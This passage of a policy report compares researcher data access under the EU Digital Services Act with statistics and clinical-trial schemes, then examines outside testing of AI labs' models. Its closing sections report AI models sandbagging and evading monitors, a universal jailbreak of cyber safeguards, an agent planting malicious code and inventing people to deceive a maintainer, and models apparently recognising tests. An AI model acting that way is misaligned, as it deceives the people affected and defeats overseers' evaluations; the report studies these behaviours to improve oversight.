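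It found that they had failed to meet five of the seven conditions. They had not proved their status as researchers, said enough about their independence from commercial interests, or shown that they could meet the security and confidentiality requirements. They had not sufficiently justified the data and time periods they asked for, or explained clearly enough what they would publish, given the data protection concerns. The other two conditions were the disclosure of funding and the purpose of the research.

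The first failure should have been the easiest to avoid, since the applicants worked full-time at universities, but they had submitted documents in the wrong language. The Irish regulator accepts documents only in English or Irish, as Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* explains. Applying in the Netherlands didn't help, because the Dutch regulator's opinion was not binding. A translation could have fixed the language problem within days, but the application would still have failed on the other four points.

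Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They had written something like a grant application, which other academics read with some goodwill. They needed a legal file with evidence for each point, because a company can challenge the regulator's decision in court. They now think researchers should involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start, but few researchers have easy access to all these people. A team from two universities may also need a contract that settles who is liable if data leaks.

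They also think they applied too early. The Irish regulator's guidance for applicants came out around the time of the refusal, so people who applied on the first day had to guess how much proof the regulator wanted. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) appeared the day after the refusal.

The data could expose weaknesses in European elections, and Goanta and Iamnitchi say that as citizens they would be disappointed if researchers could get it without strict safeguards. They don't argue that the standards are too high, which makes their account more credible than an ordinary complaint from a rejected applicant. Their account is also discouraging for other applicants, few of whom will know the rules as well as they did.

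### Asking for data that outsiders have never seen

Researchers also have to describe data they have never seen, a problem that better paperwork wouldn't solve. Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues point out in *The Great Data Standoff* that researchers must ask for specific data without being able to know everything a platform collects and stores. Platforms have that knowledge and expect a precise request. An application has to describe the data's format and scope and, where possible, its specific attributes.

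Researchers can have trouble requesting data when they don't know how a platform records it. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a platform made posts about one candidate less visible. The company might record this as a score for each post, a label on an account or a line in a log of changes to the algorithm. If the researcher asks for the score and the company uses labels, it can truthfully answer that it doesn't have the data. If the researcher asks for everything about the moderation of political posts, the regulator may find the request broader than the research needs. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) raises the same concern, that researchers who can't get broad access for privacy reasons may not know enough to make a narrow request.

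People who file FOI requests have a similar problem, but they can try again within weeks, whereas a researcher who guesses wrong about a platform's data may lose four months.

The Commission tried to solve this by requiring each company to publish a data inventory, which describes the data researchers can request and how it is structured. The inventory should cover, in particular, data about the risks the company has identified in its yearly risk assessments and about its measures against them. The company also has to suggest a suitable way to provide each kind of data and keep the inventory up to date. These inventories serve much the same purpose as governments' algorithm registers.

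The catalogues have the same weakness, because the organisation under scrutiny decides what to list. They don't have to be complete, so researchers may request data that isn't listed, but companies can also leave out whatever would be most revealing. Companies may take account of confidentiality and security when they write the catalogues, and may reuse documentation they wrote for advertisers or app developers, which is unlikely to explain how they moderate political posts.

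The catalogues have been thin so far. At the Commission's meeting in May 2026, companies were still reporting on their work to make them available. In September, according to Bruns, Weller called them "underdeveloped and highly superficial". GESIS, which advises researchers on applications, was about to launch a website to monitor the catalogues. Weller recommended that, in the meantime, researchers work out what a platform probably records about its users and content, including data that the existing research tools don't offer.

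The law also leaves it unclear what counts as data, because neither the DSA nor the Commission's regulation defines the word (Annabell, 2026, *Regulating a floating signifier*). Companies use this gap to interpret it narrowly, as ready-made, anonymous sets of numbers that combine many users. Such data would show how many posts a platform removed each month, but not the instructions that moderators follow, which Goanta and Iamnitchi wanted to read.

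In the Irish survey, 57% of researchers expected to ask for anonymous data about individual users, 55% for data about a platform's systems or governance, and 45% for combined statistics. A narrow definition would therefore exclude much of what researchers want most.

The Commission's examples count against the companies' reading, because they include individual users' histories and records of changes to moderation systems. But these examples are in the regulation's introductory part, which helps courts interpret the rules but doesn't create duties. No regulator had approved a request by mid-September, so no company had had to respond to an order and the argument was untested.

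Some researchers propose fixing this by setting in advance what data companies must provide. Pierri and colleagues propose standard categories of data, sorted by sensitivity. *Puppets or partners?* calls for a compulsory minimum, including data on how accounts coordinate. With a standard list, researchers could at least ask for data they know exists. But the list would always lag behind what companies collect, so researchers would still need the right to ask for other data.

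### Teething trouble or a bottleneck?

The delay has two common explanations. One is inexperience, in which case approvals should start to arrive as researchers and regulators learn the procedure. The other is that the route depends too heavily on one national regulator, in which case delays will get worse as more people apply.

Inexperience explains the slowness of the first months well. Applicants had little guidance, and universities had never dealt with such a procedure. Pierri and colleagues predicted misunderstandings, because researchers care most about method and openness while regulators and university data protection officers worry about legal liability. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, by Matheson, an Irish law firm that advises companies on these rules, also describes the process as new and difficult for everyone. The regulator has to judge both a company's security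 concerns and the value of a research project, under several laws.

Ireland may be a bottleneck because its regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is responsible for 15 of the 25 services that the Commission had designated by the time of the survey, including the seven that researchers most wanted to study. It expects so many applications that it encourages researchers in the EU to apply through their own country's regulator first. This can save it some work, such as checking whether a foreign institute counts as a research organisation. But it still has to assess every application itself and make a decision that would survive a challenge in an Irish court.

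It also has to keep checking that researchers meet the conditions after they get access, and can end their access if they don't. Researchers must apply separately for each platform, which adds to its work. A study of one rumour on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube needs three applications.

The regulator had set up a dedicated team by September 2025, with academics who know the subject. But it was still hiring the following spring. The recruitment firm Cpl advertised a permanent post to assess applications and improve the workflow, with a closing date of 1 April 2026, five months after the portal opened. The vacancy suggests that the regulator was still building the system while the first applications were waiting, though it doesn't prove that the team was too small.

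Lawsuits are another reason for caution. Matheson says a company that thinks a researcher has no right to any data can challenge the order in Ireland as soon as it arrives, and expects case law to develop quickly. X has already sued the regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, over a different part of its work, arguing that it had exceeded its powers in handling users' complaints. X lost in the High Court, as The Irish Times' *Elon Musk’s ‘X’ loses High Court challenge handling of complaints* (2026) reported. Even so, the regulator will probably want the first researcher it approves to have an application without obvious flaws.

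A shortage of staff can't be the whole explanation, because there have been so few applications. Ireland's regulator received at most 49 in nearly seven months, while the survey respondents alone had planned 317 for its platforms over six months. If the regulator struggled with so few, it could hardly cope with hundreds, but the more likely obstacle is the amount of proof each application requires. Hiring more people would speed up decisions, but it wouldn't help a researcher who can't describe the data or get a university lawyer's time.

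Inexperience is therefore a good explanation for the first refusals but a weaker one for the lack of any approval after almost eleven months. The best test would be to compare applications from before and after the guidance of February 2026. If the later ones do much better, the early failures were mostly due to inexperience. If applicants who followed the guidance still fail because they can't specify the data, the design of the route is at fault.

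Researchers could test whether Ireland is the problem by comparing its decisions with those of other countries' regulators on similar applications. Weller said that nobody had approved a request, which counts slightly against blaming Ireland alone. But most applications concern social media, and nearly all the most popular platforms are based in Ireland, so other regulators may have had few chances to approve anything. Researchers could also examine how waiting times change as applications increase, and how often each regulator extends its deadline.

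To make these comparisons, outsiders would need the date, outcome and reasoning of every decision. The Commission's regulation requires regulators to publish a summary of every order they send to a company. It doesn't require them to publish refusals, so the public may have to rely on rejected applicants who are willing to describe their own mistakes.

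## Does outside access to confidential data work better in other fields?

Statistics offices have for years let outside researchers analyse individual census answers, tax files and school records, and drug companies have let them analyse individual patients' results from clinical trials. Both publish figures on how this access works in practice. The long wait for platforms' internal data may therefore have causes beyond the difficulty of sharing confidential data with outsiders.

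### Applying for official statistics

The United States has 16 official statistical agencies, and researchers used to apply to each one separately for access to confidential data. A law passed in 2018 required a single application process, which started in December 2022. As director of the Office of Management and Budget, Young (2022) set out the rules in *Establishment of Standard Application Process Requirements on Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units*.

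Applicants choose from an online catalogue, which described 1,564 confidential datasets at the end of 2025. They fill in one form that explains their research question, their method and why public data isn't enough. The agency that owns the data then judges the proposal against six criteria, such as whether the project is feasible and whether the results could reveal someone's identity. It can approve the proposal, reject it or ask for changes.

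Approved researchers must still meet the agency's security requirements, which can include training, a confidentiality agreement and a background check. Anyone who deliberately discloses the data faces the same penalties as the agency's staff. Researchers can analyse much of the data only at one of more than 35 secure centres, most of them at universities and other research institutions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Availability of Federal Data* (2026).

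The 16 agencies received 317 applications in 2025 and 1,191 since the launch, according to the *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026) from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), which manages the process for them. On average, reviews finished well within the time limits.

| Who has to approve | Time limit | Average in 2025 | Average since launch |
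|---|---|---|---|
| One agency | 84 days | 53 days | 75 days |
| Several agencies | 168 days | 129 days | 115 days |
| Someone outside the scheme, such as a state government | None | Not given | 196 days |

The applications without a time limit took longest. They may also be the most complicated, so the limit may not be the only reason the other reviews were faster. For comparison, the DSA's 80 working days for a decision on internal data come to about 112 calendar days.

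A 2024 presentation from FCSM, a federal committee on statistical methods, put the approval rate at 76%. Some agencies approve nearly all applications. NCSES had approved 40 of 42 for its own data, according to its *National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics*. The annual report leaves out applications that researchers withdrew or abandoned for six months, so its figures don't show how many people gave up.

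Access through the scheme can also stop easily. In 2025, four agencies paused their reviews, postponed their application window or removed datasets from the catalogue, mostly because they lacked staff. The Bureau of Labor Statistics suspended all but six of its datasets and cancelled almost all the projects that used the suspended ones. The tax authority's statistics division couldn't take on researchers it had approved in 2024 because of a hiring freeze. The education statistics agency paused in March 2025 and had not reopened by August 2026, according to NCES's *About the Agency*. The average of 53 days presumably covers only completed reviews, so it leaves out these researchers' waits.

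Applicants have little recourse. NCSES's *Supporting Statement* explains that they can appeal a rejection only to the agency that made it. If an agency misses its deadline, the applicant can complain, and OMB must work with the agency to fix the problem. For the four agencies that paused, the remedy was to post public notices, email researchers and update OMB regularly.

### Britain's accredited researchers

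Under its main law on research with government data, Britain accredits researchers, projects and secure computer systems separately. By July 2026 it had accredited more than 6,400 researchers, nearly 1,300 projects and 12 systems, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Digital Economy Act 2017* (2026).

The process is overseen by a panel with an independent chair, at least six other independent members, and at least three people from the government bodies that provide data. The staff who run the secure systems check each project against the panel's criteria, and the panel looks only at those that need independent advice. Its members have five working days to respond. The panel publishes a list of approved projects and a summary of why it rejected others, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel* (2026).

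This decision is less independent than it looks, because the body that owns the data should normally have agreed to a project before it reaches the panel. The panel can reject a project the owner supports, but it can't force the owner to accept one. Appeals cover only whether the panel followed its own procedures.

### The five safes

Both countries judge requests by a set of rules called the "five safes".

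| Rule | Question | Typical safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people | Will the researcher handle the data properly? | Training, a signed agreement and penalties |
| Safe projects | Is this use legal, ethical and worthwhile? | Review of the proposal |
| Safe settings | Could the researcher copy or misuse the data? | A secure room or remote system |
| Safe data | Could someone recognise a person in the data? | Removal of names and other identifiers |
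| Safe outputs | Could the published results identify anyone? | Staff check results before they leave |

Data holders weigh the risks and safeguards together, so a stricter setting can make up for more sensitive data. For example, a researcher studying wages in a small town might see each worker's pay inside a secure room, but could not take out a table with a row covering only one employer.

The five rules protect the people in the data and the holder's reputation for keeping secrets, but they don't protect the researcher from a slow or evasive holder. A scheme could satisfy all five without ever delivering a dataset. The check on outputs would also need firm limits at a company. A statistics office checks whether a table could identify somebody, but a company checking research about itself might be tempted to review the conclusions too.

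### When the data has several owners

British researchers are less content than one might expect from the number of accreditations. ADR UK, a publicly funded programme that links government datasets, says in *Working with researchers* that access generally takes weeks or months, depending partly on how many data owners have to approve. But Welpton's *Trusted Research Environment Survey 2024* (2025) found that many researchers believe it takes more than a year. The survey recorded researchers' impressions rather than measured waiting times, and better evidence is scarce. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 8 December 2025* (2025), the panel's chair complained that nobody regularly collects researchers' views of the secure systems.

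The best-documented delays come from health research, where researchers often have to combine records themselves. In *The Road to Hell Winds on*, Taylor, Pagel and colleagues (2026) describe two studies of people born with heart disease. For the first, they linked five national datasets, which meant sending 39 documents, totalling 345 pages, to 11 bodies. They received the last dataset two and a half years after they started.

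The team expected the second study to be easier because it reused the same data, with some additions, but they had to start again, in a process that involved 44 documents and 12 bodies. Permission to reuse data already on their university's computers took 22 months, and the additional datasets took another 18. Three of the nine data extracts they received lacked fields or detail they had requested, and correcting one of them took 17 months. The pandemic caused some of the delay, but the team reports that forms have become longer with each new study.

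Their experience covers only two projects, and they wrote about it because it was bad. It still shows that access can take years even when nobody is trying to hide anything.

### Clinical trial data

Drug companies began to share patient-level trial data widely in 2013, when GSK launched ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com (CSDR). Other companies soon joined, and by April 2024 the site listed 3,072 trials. A researcher sends in a proposal, the companies and the site's staff check that it meets the requirements, and an independent panel reviews it. The researcher's institution then signs a data-sharing agreement, and the company prepares the data.

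CSDR publishes how many proposals get through each step, which no platform does for the DSA. These totals from CSDR's *Metrics* cover proposals submitted up to April 2024.

| Step reached | Proposals | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 757 | 100% |
| Met the requirements | 593 | 78% |
| Panel approved | 484 | 64% |
| Agreement signed | 384 | 51% |
| Data ready | 374 | 49% |
| Results published | 129 | 17% |

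The panel approved 84% of the proposals it decided on, but researchers got data for only about half of all proposals. Most of the proposals that failed did so because the researchers withdrew or stopped replying before the data was ready (218 proposals). The companies and the panel turned down another 117 or advised the researchers to resubmit them. Some of the researchers who dropped out probably changed their plans or lost their funding, and others may have tired of waiting. The number of publications should rise, since 162 projects still had access to their data.

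For proposals from 2021, the first checks took two months on average, the panel's review one month, and the agreement 1.4 months. The site's median of five months for the whole process is based on only four proposals.

Researchers can also ask about trials that the site doesn't list. By September 2022 they had asked about 1,791 of these, and the companies had refused 1,034, or 58%. Companies varied widely, with GSK agreeing to 71% of the trials it was asked about and Astellas to 10%. An independent panel matters less if the company decides which requests reach it.

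Europe's drug regulator, the European Medicines Agency, goes further by publishing trial reports without waiting for a request. Companies must submit these reports, which detail a trial's methods and results, when they apply to sell a drug. The agency began putting them online in 2016, after a decision on each drug. Companies can propose redactions for personal data and commercial secrets, but the agency decides whether to accept them. Anyone can read the reports, though they don't include the full data on every patient. But the agency suspended most publication at the end of 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and began to restart it only in September 2023.

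### What platform researchers lack

Platforms have barely produced any catalogues of their data, and researchers who want that data would gain most from a proper one. An economist who wants American wage data can look up the names and definitions of the variables before applying, whereas Goanta and Iamnitchi had to describe TikTok's internal records without having seen them. The statistical catalogues have flaws too. Three years after the American scheme began, its managers were still working with two agencies to list their available data. In Britain, where researchers complain about having too many lists to search, a report from the Economic and Social Research Council found too many inconsistent catalogues, according to CESSDA, a network of European data archives.

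A catalogue may not show whether a dataset includes enough members of a rare group for a study. Britain's panel has discussed having staff provide simple tables of overall counts, so that researchers can check before they apply. Platforms could do the same without revealing anything about individual users.

Statistics offices also have secure facilities ready before a researcher applies. More than 70 projects use the same linked dataset on British education and earnings through one secure service, according to ADR UK's *Office for National Statistics (ONS)*. Under the DSA, the regulator has to settle these arrangements for each application. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Processes* reports that even with permanent facilities, researchers in Britain wait for staff to check their results and for lawyers to review unusual agreements.

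Outside access needs funding. According to an interim evaluation from ADR UK (2024), the programme's public funding helped to acquire, link and clean more than 200 datasets that would not otherwise exist. The DSA came with no comparable fund for researchers. The American pauses show the risk of relying on public money, since agencies that lose staff tend to cut their help for outsiders first.

These schemes are less independent of data owners than they might seem. The owner keeps control of the data in both countries' official statistics, and drug companies choose which trials to list. Johnson & Johnson is an exception, because in 2014 it gave a group at Yale University the authority to decide requests for its trial data. On paper, the DSA's internal-data route is more independent than most of these schemes, though regulators have been slow to use their power to order companies to provide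 data.

### Do holders have less to fear?

A statistics office has little reason to worry about what most researchers will find, because they study workers, pupils or businesses, and bad news about wages doesn't reflect badly on the office that collected the figures. The American rules also allow the data to be used only for statistical purposes, which means describing groups without identifying any person or organisation. A study of TikTok's moderation or of a lab's safety tests would fail that condition, because it aims to learn about one named company.

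The rules let an agency reject a project that could endanger its ability to carry out its mission or collect data from the public. This is reasonable for agencies, because people might stop answering surveys if they distrusted the research. But AI labs could use the same rule to reject almost any critical study, on the grounds that it could make customers less willing to share their data.

Clinical trial data is a better test of outside access because a new analysis can show that a profitable drug works badly. Drug companies have sometimes shared data despite that risk. In 2015 an independent team reanalysed an old GSK trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in teenagers and found the drug ineffective and harmful, contrary to the original paper. GSK had given the team remote access to patients' files, but the system was so awkward that they examined only about a third of them. The trial was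 already notorious, so GSK had less to lose than it would have with a new drug.

Open conflict also appears to be rare, as only two of the 757 proposals in CSDR's figures failed because of a conflict of interest or a competitive risk. This doesn't prove that drug companies welcome criticism. They may keep their most awkward trials off the list, and many researchers use old data to answer new questions rather than to check the company's conclusions.

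The comparison with AI labs therefore holds for some problems but not others. Labs could copy the catalogues, standard forms and secure facilities, which save time whether or not the data holder welcomes the research. The high approval rates in other fields are a poor guide to how labs would respond, because they come from holders who mostly have nothing to hide or who chose what to offer. The heart researchers' experience suggests that delays aren't always due to bad faith. A lab that takes a year to provide data may be stalling, but it may also have nobody whose job is to provide it.

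### Freedom of information, the DSA and the older schemes compared

| Stage | FOI (Britain and US) | DSA public data | DSA internal data | Official statistics | Trial data (CSDR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Anyone | Independent researchers; X rejected almost all | Vetted researchers from research organisations | Vetted researchers with a statistical purpose | Researchers whose proposals meet the site's requirements |
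| Scope | Existing records of public bodies, minus exemptions | Posts and other data visible on the service | Data relevant to systemic risks; poor catalogues | Datasets in the catalogue | Listed trials; others if the company agrees |
| Decision | Public body, then an appeal body or court | Company | Regulator; no approvals by mid-September 2026 | Owner of the data; in Britain, usually accreditation too | Company checks, then a panel |
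| Delivery | Copies, often with redactions | API, with quotas | Untested | Secure centre or remote system | Data ready for 49% of proposals |
| Completeness | Some records never made or kept | About 75% of TikTok posts and 50% of Instagram posts in one audit | Untested | Faults in three of nine extracts for two health studies | Companies refused 58% of unlisted trials |
| Publication | No control by the public body | Some platforms asked to see drafts | Researchers must publish free of charge | Staff check results for identifiable people | 129 projects published so far |

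The columns cover very different applicants. An FOI requester may be a resident with a complaint about parking, while someone who applies for tax data is usually an academic who knows the field. A high approval rate can also mean that weak applicants never applied. The volumes differ too, from tens of thousands of FOI requests a year in British central government alone to a few dozen applications for platforms' internal data. The DSA's routes are also new. FOI had decades to develop its case law and practices, and the first official statistics schemes had early troubles too, so a cell that is empty for the DSA in 2026 may be filled by 2030.

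Even so, FOI and researcher mandates share some failures that are unlikely to disappear over time. Under both, whoever holds the material also searches for it and prepares it, and outsiders can seldom tell what is missing. Facebook's faulty dataset is one example. The heart researchers could spot their missing fields because they had a specification to check against, which FOI requesters and platform researchers usually lack.

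These systems also all do little about delay. An agency that answers an FOI request late is seldom penalized, and even X's fine came long after the delay had caused harm. Waiting harms the researcher far more than the data holder, because an election may pass or a grant may run out before the data arrives. Faster first decisions would help less than they seem to, since a holder who wants to delay can stall at the next stage.

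Other failures occur mainly under FOI. It has limited reach over private companies, and its broad exemptions for advice and law enforcement have no real equivalent under the DSA. It also doesn't vet requesters, so officials have far more requests to deal with.

Mandates for researcher access more often fail at the application stage, because somebody has to decide who counts as a researcher. They also depend on continuing cooperation. Unlike a document that an agency has already released, a platform's data can become less complete halfway through a study if the platform changes its API, lowers a quota or removes posts.

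The two kinds of law can sometimes make up for each other's weaknesses. Drug companies aren't subject to FOI laws, but they have to give their trial reports to the European Medicines Agency, a public body. When two companies sued to stop the agency from releasing reports to people who had requested them, the EU's highest court ruled in 2020 that such reports are not confidential by default. The companies would have had to show how releasing particular passages would harm them. People could request an AI lab's test results under FOI laws in the same way if the lab had to give them to a regulator, unless the law requiring this also kept them secret.

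## What can outside researchers see at AI labs today?

AI labs mostly decide what outsiders may examine. Some laws now require them to disclose information, but researchers who want to test a model still depend on the lab's terms of service or on an agreement that the lab can decline to renew. Brundage and colleagues, who reviewed practice up to December 2025, found that most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. Only a few could test models before release or see anything that customers couldn't.

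| Tier | Who chooses the testers | What they can test | Time | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paid use | Nobody, though the lab can close an account | Released models, with safeguards on | As long as the model is on sale | The researcher | The researcher |
| Research credits (OpenAI) | OpenAI | The same released models | 12 months | OpenAI, up to $1,000 | The researcher, under OpenAI's publication policy |
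| Invited testing | The lab | Unreleased models, usually only inputs and outputs | Often about a week | Varies | Negotiated; the lab may ask to review or approve the report |
| Government institutes | The lab and the government, by agreement | Unreleased models, sometimes with safeguards off and internal documents | Varies | Taxpayers | The institute, within its agreement with the lab |

### Paid accounts and research credits

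Anyone with a paid account can test a released model. But the lab's safeguards are on, so when the model refuses a dangerous request, the researcher can't tell whether it could have helped without them. Charnock and colleagues add that limits on the number of queries may prevent researchers from running enough tests for a reliable result. Because the model has already been released, the public is already exposed to any danger the researchers find.

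Outside researchers can lose even the access they pay for. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Secretary ordered it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to that model and to Mythos 5. Anthropic cut off every customer to avoid problems in complying, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Fable 5 was back on general release by late July, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a technical report on the new model and its safety tests, described Fable 5 as the company's most capable general-access model.

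OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000 of credit for its public models. Applicants must belong to a university, another research organisation or a non-profit, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. OpenAI reviews applications every three months, and the credit can take another four weeks to arrive, so someone who just misses a review may wait about four months. That is a long wait given how quickly new models appear. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September.

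The credits make research cheaper, but they don't let researchers see more of the models. For example, OpenAI lists interpretability, the study of how models work on the inside, among the topics it wants to support, but a researcher with credits still gets only what the public API provides, which doesn't include the model's weights or activations.

OpenAI and Anthropic also fund fellowships for outsiders. OpenAI offers its fellows a stipend, computing support and mentoring, but no access to internal systems. Anthropic has supported more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from the programme. The fellows have produced useful research, but Anthropic pays and mentors them to study its priority questions, so the programme is a poor substitute for independent scrutiny.

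### Testing by invitation

Before an important release, labs often ask a few specialist organisations to test the model. METR mostly measures what models can do without human help, while Apollo Research looks for signs that they deceive people.

The lab chooses the testers and sets most of the terms. METR received an earlier version of GPT-4.5 one week before the model's release. In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for early access to models such as o3-mini. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) limited participants to safety research, allowed the company to read their prompts and the model's answers to enforce the terms, and let it withdraw access.

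Labs sometimes demand control over publication in exchange for information. OpenAI gave METR sensitive details for its evaluation of GPT-5, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this in the report and added that no other report on its website had needed such approval.

Brundage and colleagues report that some evaluators depend on labs for funding as well as access. METR has traditionally taken no money from labs for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models.

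In 2026 system cards, outside testers often agree with the lab. Anthropic concluded in June that Mythos 5 was well below the level of Anthropic's own engineers at AI research and development, and reported that METR's tests were consistent with this. Anthropic reported the same kind of agreement for Fable 5.1. Such agreement is reassuring only if METR had enough time and access to find an error if there was one.

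### Agreements with governments

Government institutes have had some of the deepest access. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a research paper for RUSI. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tests models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic have given both institutes several versions of their safeguards, details of known weaknesses, and the scores that safety filters assign to prompts. AISI publishes some results for individual models, and the *Frontier AI Trends Report* was its first public analysis of trends across all its tests.

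This access is still voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). At the time only selected American organisations could use the model, but Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 in the same way and still let AISI test it (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

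Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had reviewed them, on the grounds that the companies are American (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Kelly (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*) counted this as Anthropic's second refusal within a month. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI would keep its access to models before release (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

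A US executive order in June 2026 created a voluntary preview that gives the government access to the most capable models before any other outside tester. The threshold for including a model is classified, so outsiders can't check whether a lab has skipped the preview.

### Three levels of access, four of assurance

Evaluators and labs have lacked a common way to describe the access a tester received. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels for tests of dangerous capabilities. Each level includes everything in the one before.

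| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Inputs, outputs and chain of thought; versions that don't refuse requests; safety filters that testers can switch off | Instructions built into the system, risky topics in the training data, basic statements about the lab's own tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the tester's own data; probabilities of each possible next word; the safety filters' responses | How the lab ran its own tests; the model's tools and settings | At least 20 working days |
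| AL3 | Activations and gradients; full control over fine-tuning; direct access to the safety filters | Breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports | More than 20 working days |

Even the lowest level, AL1, requires at least 20 working days, a figure from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. METR had a week with GPT-4.5 and outside evaluators had a week with Claude Sonnet 4, each about a quarter of that minimum. By this standard, neither test reached AL1, however good the access to the model was.

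Charnock and colleagues think labs could offer AL2 now, since labs have already provided most of its parts at one time or another. The researchers found no case of outside evaluators getting white-box access to a closed model, but they worked from public information, so some labs may have given more access than they could find. They also based the levels partly on their own reading of the EU code, and labs may dispute that reading.

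Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) instead describe how much confidence an audit of a lab deserves, and the higher levels cover the whole company.

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | When it might be feasible (estimate from January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, mostly through inputs and outputs; some documents and interviews | Already |
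| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to the main systems; samples of training logs; past incidents; staff from several departments | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any process or decision | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything in AAL-3, with several independent teams, tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Possibly late 2027 |

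The dates for the top two levels assume heavy investment. At AAL-1, auditors rely mainly on what the company tells them, so they may catch honest mistakes but would probably miss fraud. Only at AAL-4 could they rule out serious deception. Brundage and colleagues want all frontier developers to meet at least AAL-1, and the leading ones to reach AAL-2 soon. They consider METR's review of an Anthropic report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work to be one of the first AAL-1 audits. Several of them work for organisations that carry out or promote such audits, so they have an interest in the market they describe.

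The two scales can give very different results for the same lab, because deep access to one model may provide only weak assurance about the company. For example, a company could give an evaluator all the weights of one model, which would satisfy the model part of AL3, while internally running a more dangerous model that the evaluator didn't know about.

### Is the model weak, or is it hiding something?

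Black-box access isn't enough to answer some questions, however many tests the evaluator runs. One is whether a model that does badly on a dangerous task is unable to do it or is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging is a practical concern because OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform strategically in ways that evaded even monitors designed to catch this, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

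Suppose an evaluator gives a model 60 hacking tasks and it solves 12, or 20% (the numbers are invented). The margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, and with 6,000 tasks it would shrink to about one point. But a weak model and one that is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) could both score 20%, so the evaluator can't use a more precise score to tell which one this is.

Reading the chain of thought may help if the model writes down its intention to fail. Astra's written reasoning is shorter and more compressed than that of Sol, another OpenAI model, so monitors have less to read.

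An evaluator who can fine-tune the model can run a better test. They train it on 50 worked solutions to other hacking tasks, too few to teach it much, and then repeat the original 60 tasks. For comparison, they do the same with a model they know to be weak.

| Result after fine-tuning | Tested model | Weak comparison model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large jump | 42 of 60 | 15 of 60 | The tested model already had the skill and wasn't using it |
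| Little change | 14 of 60 | 15 of 60 | The tested model is probably weak too |

The second result is less conclusive than the first, because the training may have failed to bring out a skill the model has. An evaluator with white-box access could also tell the model to fail some harmless tasks on purpose, record its activations, and train a simple program called a probe to recognise the pattern. If the same pattern appeared during the hacking tasks, the evaluator would have a reason to distrust the low score.

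None of these methods is certain to work on the most capable models. White-box methods have done well at uncovering harmful behaviour and possible sandbagging in open models, but outside evaluators haven't had the access to try them on closed ones.

### What outside tests find and miss

Even short tests have revealed serious problems. In April 2026, AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks. In six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards in general rather than for a single request.

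OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that other outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks they had verified. But AISI, which had found the flaw, couldn't confirm the fix because it couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). METR had a similar problem with GPT-4.5, since it tested an earlier version than the one OpenAI released. A longer test doesn't necessarily solve this, because the lab may keep changing the model during testing.

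AISI also found worrying behaviour in Anthropic's models. In cyber tests, it recorded 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), and 17 of them involved Mythos 5. In one run, an AI agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer didn't accept it, and investigators found no real harm.

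AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet and turned off Anthropic's cyber safeguards, so the 8% doesn't describe what ordinary customers would see. But Anthropic acknowledged that failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed. It had judged the risk from the model's own misbehaviour to be very low when it released Mythos 5 in June. In its own later simulation, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs with Mythos 5 and about 30% with Mythos 5.1, though it warned that these figures don't predict real-world behaviour.

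These cases are good evidence that outsiders can find problems a lab has overlooked, or at least hasn't fixed. Labs rarely publish what they knew before the outside test began, so it is unclear how often this happens.

Evaluators may also lack the information they need to interpret their results. When evaluating GPT-5, METR had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal ones. Apollo Research found low rates of deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but worried that the model had recognised it was being tested. Full transcripts of the lab's own tests might have helped Apollo determine whether it had.

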